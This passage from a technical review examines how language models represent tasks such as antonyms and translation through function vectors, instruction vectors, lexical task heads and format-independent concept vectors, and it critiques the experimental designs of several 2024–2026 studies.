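| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| A longer sentence about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
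| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% |

Without a vector, GPT-J scored below 1% on every prompt for the last three tasks. The antonym vector raised accuracy from 0–3% to 46–68%. Only the correct opposite counts, so a vector that merely made the model answer in one word could not have produced this gain.

The last prompt is the most informative for antonyms because its wording specifies the wrong relation. With the vector, GPT-J completed "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct". The prompt cannot have supplied the relation "opposite of", so the vector must at least have selected it.

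The prompt "When I think of x, I usually" gave the lowest accuracy for every task in the table except antonyms. This prompt needs a verb before the answer. With the antonym vector, GPT-J wrote "think of stand" for "sit". With the Spanish translation vector, it wrote the verb in Spanish too, giving "pense sobre zapatos" for "shoes". Most of the vectors apparently work less well when the answer can't come immediately, although the five-token limit may explain some of the drop.

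These percentages are not directly comparable with the zero-shot results, because the zero-shot test checks a single token, whereas here GPT-J had five tokens to give the answer and received the vector at each one. This difference probably explains why the past-tense vector reached only 19.7% in its own template but 49 to 67% in four of the five sentences.

For some prompts, the English-to-French vector led GPT-J to keep writing in French after translating the word. After "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J wrote "'lien', et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme", which repeats the whole English sentence in French. After the dictionary prompt with "knight", it wrote "chevalier" and continued in French about reading a book. Because the vector came from single-word demonstrations, Todd and colleagues conclude that it had captured more than the task in those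 demonstrations.

Another reading is that the vector partly encodes "write in French", which is enough to translate a word when the context makes its meaning the obvious continuation. The repeated injections would keep pushing the model towards French, as would the French words already written. Some Spanish continuations look more like a push towards a language than like translation, and one switched from English to Spanish mid-sentence. These few chosen examples can't show how often either happens, but they count against the idea that the vector encodes only a one-word answer format.

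With the vector for capital cities, GPT-J named the capital in a way that fit the surrounding sentence. For example, it continued "A couple of years ago I visited Grenada, and" with "I was in the capital, St. George's". Accuracy on three prompts of this kind was 57 to 72% with the vector and 4 to 23% without it.

### Extracting a vector from an instruction

Inserting a task vector into natural text changes the prompt that receives it, but the prompt it is extracted from can change too. The instruction "Give the opposite of this word" specifies the same task as a list of antonym pairs, but the model can read the task directly instead of inferring it from examples. If a task vector encodes the relation abstractly, both kinds of prompt should produce much the same vector.

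Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on 50 of the tasks Todd and colleagues had used. They studied 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama family and from OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

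To obtain instructions, they showed a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, some demonstrations of each task and asked it to write prompts for a smaller model. This gave about 200 short instructions per task and a similar number of longer ones. The antonym instructions included "Reverse the semantic meaning" and "Identify the antithesis of this word". For each model and task, they kept the five that gave the best accuracy. The query followed in the usual layout ("Q: clean", "A:"), so both kinds of prompt ended the same way, and any difference between the resulting vectors can't come from the last few tokens.

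As in the original recipe, they averaged every head's output over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, 20 for each of the five instructions. The difficulty lies in the corrupted prompts, because an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the whole instruction with an uninformative text and measured each head's effect as before. They used three kinds of replacement, each matched to the instruction in length and in how probable the model finds it:

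- *Equally probable tokens.* They built a string token by token, choosing each so that its probability given the preceding ones was close to that of the corresponding token in the instruction. The result is gibberish, such as "Success bearings line example" in place of "Create an opposing term".
- *Real text.* They took the opening of a passage from Wikipedia, such as "Based in Toledo".
- *Instructions for other tasks.* An example is "Provide the plural version".

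The choice of replacement can affect which heads score well. A head that signals only that there is a task should score low when the replacement is an instruction for plurals, which also indicates a task, but could score well when it is gibberish or a Wikipedia sentence. In practice, the top heads were much the same under all three replacements. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over the three replacements and both lengths of instruction, then summed the average outputs of the best 20 heads, as for an ordinary function vector.

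### How well instruction vectors work

In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, which is still well short of what the instructions themselves achieve. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.7% with no instruction and 85.1% on average with the five best ones in its prompt. With ten demonstrations it scored 84.6%, so it could do the tasks about equally well from either kind of prompt.

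Instruction vectors were much more effective in post-trained models than in base ones. They worked worst in base Llama 3.1 8B, partly because of the choice of layer. Davidson and colleagues injected every vector a third of the way through each model's layers, and this model did better with injection at a different depth.

They tested example vectors mainly in prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations and instruction vectors mainly in zero-shot prompts, because each setting resembles the one the vector came from. Example vectors produced higher accuracy, but the comparison is unfair because the settings differed. When they swapped the settings, accuracy fell for both kinds of vector, and it fell more for instruction vectors. This is evidence against full invariance, since a vector that encoded only the task should not depend so much on whether the prompt resembles its source. But the loss could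 also have a simpler cause, which is that shuffled demonstrations contain misleading answers and a weaker vector would be less able to override them.

### Different heads for examples and instructions

Demonstrations and instructions mostly led to different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models, in both the base and post-trained versions. Yin and Steinhardt found that, with demonstrations, disabling these heads does much more damage than disabling induction heads. The small overlap suggests that the model gets the task from instructions through a different mechanism.

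Even so, an overlap of 4 to 7 heads is far more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.4 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, and 0.6 in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672. The real overlap is at least ten times as large in both models, which fits the conclusion of Davidson and colleagues that the two mechanisms are different but partly shared.

The overlap may also understate how much the model reuses. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for demonstrations had average effects two to five times as large as those of the top 20 heads for instructions, so the instruction signal seems to be spread more thinly over many heads. When many heads have similar small effects, chance partly determines which of them rank in the top 20.

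The overlap could also be lower because the corrupted prompts differ. Shuffled antonym pairs still show that the answers are single English words, so patching in a head that carries this information has little effect. Gibberish or a line from Wikipedia doesn't show this, so the same head could look important there. Two prompts might then have different top heads even if the model used all its heads in the same way for both.

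*Causal Head Gating* (2025) gives independent evidence for separate routes, using a method that turns attention heads off instead of adding their outputs. It fitted a mask over a model's heads so that the model could no longer do five tasks from examples but could still do them from instructions, or the reverse, and then tested whether the mask had the same effect on a sixth task. With plurals held out, the mask meant to remove instruction-following reduced accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0% and on examples only from 98% to 92%. The opposite mask was less selective, reducing accuracy on examples to 0% but also accuracy on instructions from 98% to 21%. So for plurals, the model could still work from examples without the heads it needed for instructions, but it mostly could not work from instructions without the heads it needed for examples.

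### Mixing heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs on the other. If a model used the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, it should make little difference which kind they used to choose the heads.

All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. Vectors from heads chosen with instructions and recorded on demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than vectors from heads chosen with demonstrations and recorded on instructions. The exception was base models tested on shuffled demonstrations. Vectors built from heads with almost no effect, or with harmful effects, left accuracy at or below the baseline, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked.

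Davidson and colleagues infer that instruction-following uses heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. They support this with the causal effects of each set of heads in both settings. The table gives the average increase in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, when one head is patched:

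| Model | Example heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts | Example heads, instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The causal effects don't clearly support the asymmetry. In absolute terms, the instruction heads help more in example prompts than the example heads do in instruction prompts, but the strongest heads also have larger effects in example prompts. Relative to the heads chosen for each setting, the example heads transfer better. They achieve 28 to 50% of the effect of the instruction heads in instruction prompts, while the instruction heads achieve 16 to 25% of the effect of the example heads in example prompts.

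That leaves the accuracies of the mixed vectors, which have a similar problem. The better mixture also has the activations from demonstrations, which may carry a stronger signal, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the heads.

### Adding both vectors at once

Davidson and colleagues added the vector from examples and the vector from instructions to the residual stream at the same layer. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of their four main models, with base Llama 3.1 8B again the exception. They take this as evidence that the two vectors carry complementary information, and suggest that this may explain why it helps to include both instructions and examples in a prompt.

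Davidson and colleagues' own control weakens this argument. Adding two vectors makes the intervention larger, so they also tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this did about as well as adding both vectors, or better. The duplicate was less competitive when they used the best layer for each model, or tested the vectors in the settings that didn't match their sources. So some of the benefit probably comes from combining different information, but they don't establish how much.

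There is a further difficulty. Suppose the example vector is $r + d$ and the instruction vector is $r + i$, where $r$ encodes the relation and $d$ and $i$ depend on the kind of prompt. Then the sum of the two vectors and the doubled example vector are

$$(r + d) + (r + i) = 2r + d + i, \qquad 2(r + d) = 2r + 2d$$

The sum and the doubled single vector both double the relation $r$. If the model responds mainly to $r$, they should work about equally well. If $d$ and $i$ also interfere, the sum could work better, because it doubles neither of them. An advantage for the sum would then suggest a *shared* component, not complementary ones. A better test would tune the strength of each vector separately and compare the best single vector with the best combination. Even that would show only whether combining helps, not which part of the vectors is responsible.

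### Instruction vectors in base models

Post-training makes a model better at following instructions. It might do this by teaching the later layers to carry out tasks on request, or by teaching the model to turn an instruction into a signal that the later layers could already use. Davidson and colleagues tested this by extracting instruction vectors from post-trained models and adding them to the corresponding base models.

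In three of the base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the vectors raised accuracy almost to the level they reached in the post-trained versions. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, they had little effect or did slight harm. Where the transfer succeeded, the base model's later layers must already have been able to respond to the vector, which fits the idea that the vector is a trigger. The base model seems to lack a reliable way of producing that trigger from an instruction.

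The OLMo developers released a version of their model from each stage of post-training, so researchers can see when this ability appears. Instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good responses, and again after preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the better of two responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added very little. Vectors from demonstrations worked at every stage, including in the base model.

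### A representation that examples and instructions share

Davidson and colleagues are careful about the limits of their negative result. They say that they cannot prove that common task representations don't exist, only that their methods did not find any. They studied function vectors and not hidden-state task vectors, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with simple tasks and one layout for the query. (They also worked only with text, although other researchers have applied instruction vectors to images.)

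Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, later did find something that the two kinds of prompt share. They decoded the output of each attention head into words and looked for heads whose words named the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse" among its top words for the prompt "The antonym of push is". It also gave them for a list of antonym pairs ending in "push". That list doesn't contain the word "antonym" or "opposite", so the model must have inferred the task from the pairs.

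Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Over 17 tasks in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for examples and instructions. A head qualified if at least one of its top ten words matched a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts, which is a low threshold. The researchers chose the terms themselves, but lists written by other language models gave comparable heads.

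They then tested whether the shared heads affect the model's answers. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled them up, and patched them into zero-shot prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had answered wrongly. The outputs raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from examples or from any of several wordings of an instruction. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect when the task was naming its capital, even though the two tasks share some of the heads. This is good evidence for invariance because the heads and the target prompts stayed the same and only the source of the outputs changed.

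The lexical task heads are largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model. This may be partly because researchers choose function-vector heads by averaging each head's effect over all tasks. A head that writes "opposite" for antonyms but doesn't help with most other tasks would get a low average. Davidson and colleagues chose their heads for instructions in the same way, so they could easily have missed a head that helps with one task in both kinds of prompt.

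The shared heads may also explain some of the variation between templates. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the same antonyms could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs in failing prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, the model got some of the answers right, and more of the later heads that retrieve answers produced the right word.

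An ambiguous demonstration can weaken activation. In a task that matched products to their makers, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could give either the missile's maker or its country. Prompts with this pair tended to activate the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more, and the model sometimes named a product's country instead of its maker.

These heads are only part of the mechanism, since patching them recovered from 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that function vectors, which do depend on the kind of prompt, may account for some of the rest. Their method finds only what a head expresses in words, and they chose tasks with simple verbal descriptions, so it could miss a shared representation of a task that is hard to name.

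## Multiple-choice prompts and the search for format-independent concept vectors

Yang and colleagues found heads that examples and instructions share by decoding the heads' outputs into words. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues searched for shared heads with a method that doesn't rely on words, and across a larger change of format. They compared open-ended prompts, where the model writes the answer itself, with multiple-choice prompts of roughly this kind:

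> clean: (a) loud, (b) dirty, (c) early, (d) soft → (b)

The relation is still "opposite of", but the word "dirty" is already in the prompt and the model has to answer with its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolated this extra step with very easy questions, such as asking for the colour of corn right after stating that corn is yellow. All the models tested could write "yellow" every time, but not all could reliably pick its letter. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with 32 layers, patching traced the choice of letter mainly to layer 24, well above the layers where function vectors work best. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2024) identified a small set of heads that select the right option and copy it. These heads were much the same across languages and numbers of options.

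A vector from multiple-choice prompts will therefore probably contain information about choosing among options. Opiełka and colleagues wanted to know whether it also contains "opposite of" in the same form as a vector from open-ended prompts.

The experiments used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple → fruit"), causes and effects ("rain → wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice prompts. There were 50 prompts per relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. Open-ended prompts had five demonstrations and multiple-choice prompts had three. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

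The wrong options in the multiple-choice prompts were drawn at random from other answers for the same relation. In one prompt, the options for "spherical" were "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". Only "flat" has to do with shape, so a model could choose it without knowing that the task was to find opposites. Answering the multiple-choice prompts therefore depends less on identifying the relation than answering the open-ended ones does.

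### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests whether the pattern of similarities among activations matches a hypothesis. Suppose there are only four prompts, in this order: antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice. For each prompt, the researcher records one attention head's output at the last token, and then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. With invented numbers, the result for head X might be the matrix on the left:

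$$
S_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.7 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The matrix $D$ encodes the hypothesis that prompts with the same relation produce similar outputs, with a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between the six entries below the diagonal of $S_X$ and the corresponding entries of $D$. Head X gets 0.83, the maximum here, because its two same-relation pairs (0.8 and 0.7) are more similar than all the others. The maximum is below 1 because $D$ contains only two different values.

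Now take a head Y whose output depends mostly on format:

$$
S_Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.0 & 0.8 \\ 0.9 & 0.0 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Head Y's score for relation is exactly 0, and its score for format, computed with a matrix that marks pairs with the same format, is 0.83. Yet the head does encode the relation, since prompts that share only the relation have similarities of 0.2 and 0.3, while prompts that share neither relation nor format have 0.1 and 0.0. The relation score is 0 because format affects the head's output more. This kind of analysis therefore finds heads in which the relation dominates and can miss heads that encode it less strongly than something else.

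Opiełka and colleagues did this for every head, with about 550,000 pairs of prompts instead of six. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector. For comparison, they built function vectors from the heads with the largest average indirect effects, measured over all three formats and not just open-ended English. Each vector used from one head in Llama 3.1 8B to five in the two largest models.

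### Function vectors that cluster by format

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different relations. Concept vectors clustered by relation instead, but format still had some influence, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a prompt type.

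The function vectors may have clustered by format because the model was about to write a letter in one format and a word in the other. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters, so that the model chose from a plain list and answered with the word. The function vectors from these prompts still clustered by format, so the letters weren't the cause.

The multiple-choice prompts also have fewer demonstrations and a different layout, with "Response:" in place of "A:" before the answer. Another difference, which may matter most, is that they contain the answer. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that function-vector heads were particularly sensitive to whether the model had to extract the answer from the prompt or generate it. Separating the effects of these differences would require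 more tests, such as open-ended prompts in the multiple-choice layout.

The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence against a shared component than it seems. In the earlier example, where the vectors had a large format component, the cosine was 0.1 between formats and 0.9 within a format. Opiełka and colleagues found similar values, so their function vectors could well contain an identical "antonym" component in both formats.

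Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared component by narrowing the set of heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads were among the ten most important for each of the three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads clustered by relation, so the heads encode the relation in that format. But for the same relation, the outputs were again nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They conclude that any abstract representation in these heads is not linearly accessible in a format-independent way. This conclusion is too strong, because large format-specific components could again hide a shared direction. A better test would subtract each format's average vector before comparing the outputs.

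The two formats could share a code for relations even if their vectors were exactly orthogonal. Orthogonality would rule out a common direction, unless other parts of the vectors happened to cancel its contribution to the dot product. But the model could represent relations in multiple-choice prompts by rotating the open-ended vectors, so that $v_{\text{MC}} = R\,v_{\text{open}}$ for some fixed rotation $R$. Each relation's vectors in the two formats could then be orthogonal, and cosine similarity between them would not detect the shared code. The similarities among relations would still be exactly the same in both formats. Later layers could use the shared code if they also had access to the format.

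Other work has found activations that are stable across formats and also affect the answer. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied factual relations such as country to capital in Llama 3 8B. They identified 73 directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream and patched only those from prompts with correct demonstrations into corrupted prompts. This restored 79% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other directions restored none. When they rewrote prompts in three styles (symbols, questions and ordinary sentences), activations from different styles had a cosine similarity of 0.98 within the 73 directions and 0.79 outside them.

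However, this doesn't show that the *relation* has a format-independent representation. Tang and colleagues chose the directions by how well they predicted the output vectors of the correct answers at layer 30 of 32, where the model has nearly finished its computation. The directions may mostly encode the answer, which is the same word, such as "Paris", in all three styles. They also didn't test multiple-choice prompts, where the answer would be a letter.

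### Two largely different sets of heads

The heads that make up concept vectors are not the ones that make up function vectors. The table shows how many heads the two rankings have in common, together with the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share on average:

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Chance level for top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
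| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The zero overlap in the top five shows that the two methods pick out different heads, but not that a head can't be both causally important and format-independent, since even two unrelated rankings would almost never share a head in their top five. Further down the rankings, the overlap is about three to seven times the chance level. Some of this is expected because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers. Most heads also have an average indirect effect close to zero, so their order in the function-vector ranking may be partly noise.

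A head has to separate all seven relations to get a high score, so the search for concept heads could miss a head that responds only to antonyms. The lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues described might be of this type.

### Steering prompts that mix two tasks

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with demonstrations of two tasks. Three demonstrations showed a relation such as antonyms, two showed English-to-French translation, and the query could belong to either. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B by itself preferred the translation. It gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector at the last token. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

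| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet (+56), fresh (+16), bland (+6) | sweet (+49), fresh (+8), bland (+3) |
| French, open-ended | su (+31), dou (+27), frais (+5), fade (+5) | sweet (+54), fresh (+9), bland (+3) |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket (+53), A (+1) | sweet (+35), fresh (+12), bland (+4) |

The concept vector was nearly invariant, promoting the same English words whichever prompts it came from. The function vector's effect depended on its source. With French prompts, it promoted French counterparts of the same opposites of "salty", including "frais" (fresh) and "fade" (bland), so the relation was preserved across languages. With multiple-choice prompts, it promoted the opening bracket that comes before a letter, and none of the top five tokens was an opposite of "salty".

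In the two large models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. The effect was negligible in the two small models. The mixed prompts contain French translations but no Spanish, so the vector seems to carry a general signal for a foreign language, while the prompt determines which one. This makes it less likely that the French function vector contains "antonym, in French".

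With a concept vector, the prompt also seems to determine the output language. In the test with Spanish prompts described earlier, a concept vector from English antonyms favoured Spanish opposites. The function vector also pushes the output away from English, which the concept vector apparently doesn't do.

Across the seven relations, function vectors had larger effects when they came from open-ended English prompts like those in the mixed test. When extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts, concept vectors more often kept a positive effect, while function vectors often got worse, especially those from multiple choice. Some function vectors stayed consistent for particular relations and models.

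Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities $p$ under a vector from one format with its probabilities $q$ under a vector from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $w$ and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Concept vectors had lower divergences than function vectors, with a bigger gap for multiple choice than for French. But two vectors that did nothing would also have a divergence of zero, so the weaker effects of concept vectors probably account for some of their advantage. The "salty" example is better evidence of consistency because the concept vectors clearly had a strong effect there.

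The steering strength could also have put function vectors at a disadvantage. For each model, the researchers chose the strength and number of heads that gave the best average effect on antonym prompts across all source formats. They report one setting per model, which multiplies the vector by 10 or 15, and apparently used it for both kinds of vector. In the 2025 version, function vectors worked best at their natural strength, while concept vectors worked best at ten times theirs. Multiplying a function vector by ten also amplifies the format information it contains, which could make an unwanted bracket or French word more likely.

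In the 2025 results, concept vectors from French antonym prompts steered about as well as those from English ones, and better than function vectors from French prompts. But neither kind of vector had much effect when it came from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggested that concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts weren't similar enough to those from the other format, with an average cosine of 0.7 compared with 0.8 between languages. Steering from multiple-choice prompts did work in the 2026 study, which used more relations to choose the heads, different mixed prompts and new settings. Any of these changes could explain the different result, so the finding seems to depend on details of the method.

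Concept vectors already performed poorly on zero-shot prompts in 2025. Function vectors reached about 50% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors reached 14% and 2%. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task that the prompt doesn't specify, while concept vectors can only strengthen a relation that is already there.

### Patching heads from one format into another

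Researchers usually find function-vector heads by patching activations between prompts with the same format. This might favour format-specific heads and hide concept heads that have a causal effect across formats. The cross-format patching mentioned earlier was meant to check this. The table gives the results for all six directions in Llama 3.1 70B. An effect of 0.23 means that patching the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average.

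| Patched from | Patched into | Effect of the best head | Top five shared with function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

No concept-vector head was among the top five in any of the six directions. This agrees with a 2025 check in which the researchers added French and multiple-choice antonyms to the prompts used to choose function-vector heads, and 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. So patching within a single format doesn't explain the failure to find concept heads.

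The transfer from multiple choice to open-ended English is more surprising, because function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Even so, one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts was enough to restore a good part of the open-ended answer. That output must contain something that later layers can use in both formats, which is the best evidence in the study that function-vector heads carry a shared component. A general signal to answer with a related word might also help, so a patch from a different relation would show how much of the effect comes from the relation itself.

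Differences between the two interventions may explain why the function vector from multiple choice pushed the model towards a bracket. Patching replaces one head's output at its own layer and natural strength, while steering adds the outputs of five heads, multiplied by ten, at a single layer. The format signal may come from other heads in the sum, or it may become disruptive only at high strength.

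Patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, but this may have little to do with the content of the patch. Because the wrong options are random, the model may answer correctly even after corruption, which would leave little room for improvement. And if the researchers counted the letter as the answer, a head's average output couldn't indicate the right one, since it varies from prompt to prompt. There is no comparison with patching from one multiple-choice prompt into another. If that effect were also about 0.02, the low figures would not be evidence for or against transfer between formats.

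### The role of concept heads

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations for the separation between the two sets of heads. The first is that concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads execute it, which would explain why concept vectors can strengthen a task but rarely start one. The second is that concept heads belong to a backup circuit that the model doesn't normally need. Other researchers have found such redundancy in language models, and the two sets of heads lie in similar layers, which suggests that they could work in parallel.

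The patching results are some evidence against the idea that concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads then execute it. If function-vector heads depended on concept heads, patching a concept head into a corrupted prompt should indirectly improve the answer. However, the experiments patched one head at a time, so this effect might not appear if several concept heads had to change together. A more direct test would be to disable the concept heads and check whether function vectors still differ between relations.

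A later study with some of the same authors, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence against a pure backup circuit. The researchers tested 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, which B completes, with words or symbols in place of the letters. They chose concept heads by representational similarity, using prompts that varied in vocabulary and in whether they offered answer options. They then set the outputs of growing numbers of heads to zero.

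Disabling the top concept heads reduced accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than disabling the same number of random heads. For function-vector heads, the largest difference was 42.6 points. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, disabling either kind reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads in all 17 models. This suggests that concept heads are not only a backup, because disabling a backup while the main circuit was intact should have made little difference.

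These figures don't isolate the effect of the concept heads well, though. The 20.7-point loss came after disabling 19.5% of all heads, which would be about 1,000 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A set that large probably contains many heads that also rank highly as function-vector heads. The random sets also weren't matched to the concept heads by layer, so some of the damage could come from removing more heads in important layers. The study therefore weakens the claim that concept heads have no causal role, but it doesn't establish what the top few contribute.

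Concept heads can also represent the task correctly when the model gets the answer wrong. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues compared open-ended prompts that models answered correctly with ones they answered incorrectly, and found that the concept vectors could encode the right relation in both. Some of these errors may reflect uncertainty about the particular word, or queries with more than one good answer. Pinier and colleagues disabled 130 heads that attend to repeated items in Llama 3.1 70B, which reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern in every trial from the outputs of later concept heads.

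### The test of "previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". Some prompts used pairs from familiar lists, such as "Monday → Tuesday" or "seven → eight". Others showed a row of letters or words mixed with dots and one asterisk, and the model had to give the letter or word just before or after the asterisk. Llama 3.1 70B scored 98% on the lists and 62% on the rows.

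No head clearly grouped the "previous" and "next" prompts by relation. The highest score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. If each relation has the same number of prompts, the maximum possible score is about 0.87 for two relations and 0.82 for three. The best head was therefore close to the maximum for the verbal relations but far below it for "previous" and "next".

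Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models represent "previous" and "next" poorly or not at all, and they link this to the models' failures on letter-string puzzles. In one such puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", and the model has to change "ghi" in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B solved 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% when the puzzle supplied an alphabet with two letters out of order, and none with ten or more out of order. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% means seven correct answers. The link is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't intervene on any representation of "next" to test whether accuracy on the puzzles changed.

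Other studies have found components that do apply "next" in more than one domain. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that map an item to the one after it, and examines one in Pythia 1.4B. This head acts on features that numbers share with ordered lists such as months, and the researchers used these features to steer the model on different successor tasks.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", from which a model can infer that it should add one to the true result. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, six attention heads were necessary for adding the one. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from ordinary sums, accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the correct sum every time. The same mechanism also operated in base-8 addition and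 in multiple-choice questions with shifted answers.

These findings are compatible with the low similarity scores. The output of a head that computes the next item depends on the item, so its outputs for "Monday" and "seven" may be quite different even though it does the same thing to both. Ye and colleagues also found that each head contributed a different part of the operation. For example, one promoted the next number while another suppressed the original number. Representational similarity analysis scores each head separately, based on whether its outputs stay similar whenever the relation is the same. It can detect something like a label for "next", but it would miss a shared procedure for computing the next item.

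## Transfer between languages

Function vectors from French antonym pairs pushed large models towards French answers in Opiełka and colleagues' mixed prompts, but concept vectors from the same pairs did not. Such results involve three questions that are easier to answer separately. Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from French pairs such as "chaud → froid". Would English pairs have given an equally good vector? Does the vector also work on a German query, such as "sauber" (clean)? If it does, is the answer in French, German or English?

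Few experiments vary all three languages, those of the examples, the query and the answer. A test with fixed English labels can show whether the language of the examples or the query matters, but not whether the vector sets the language of the answer. A test on translation from English varies only the language of the answer.

### The language of the examples

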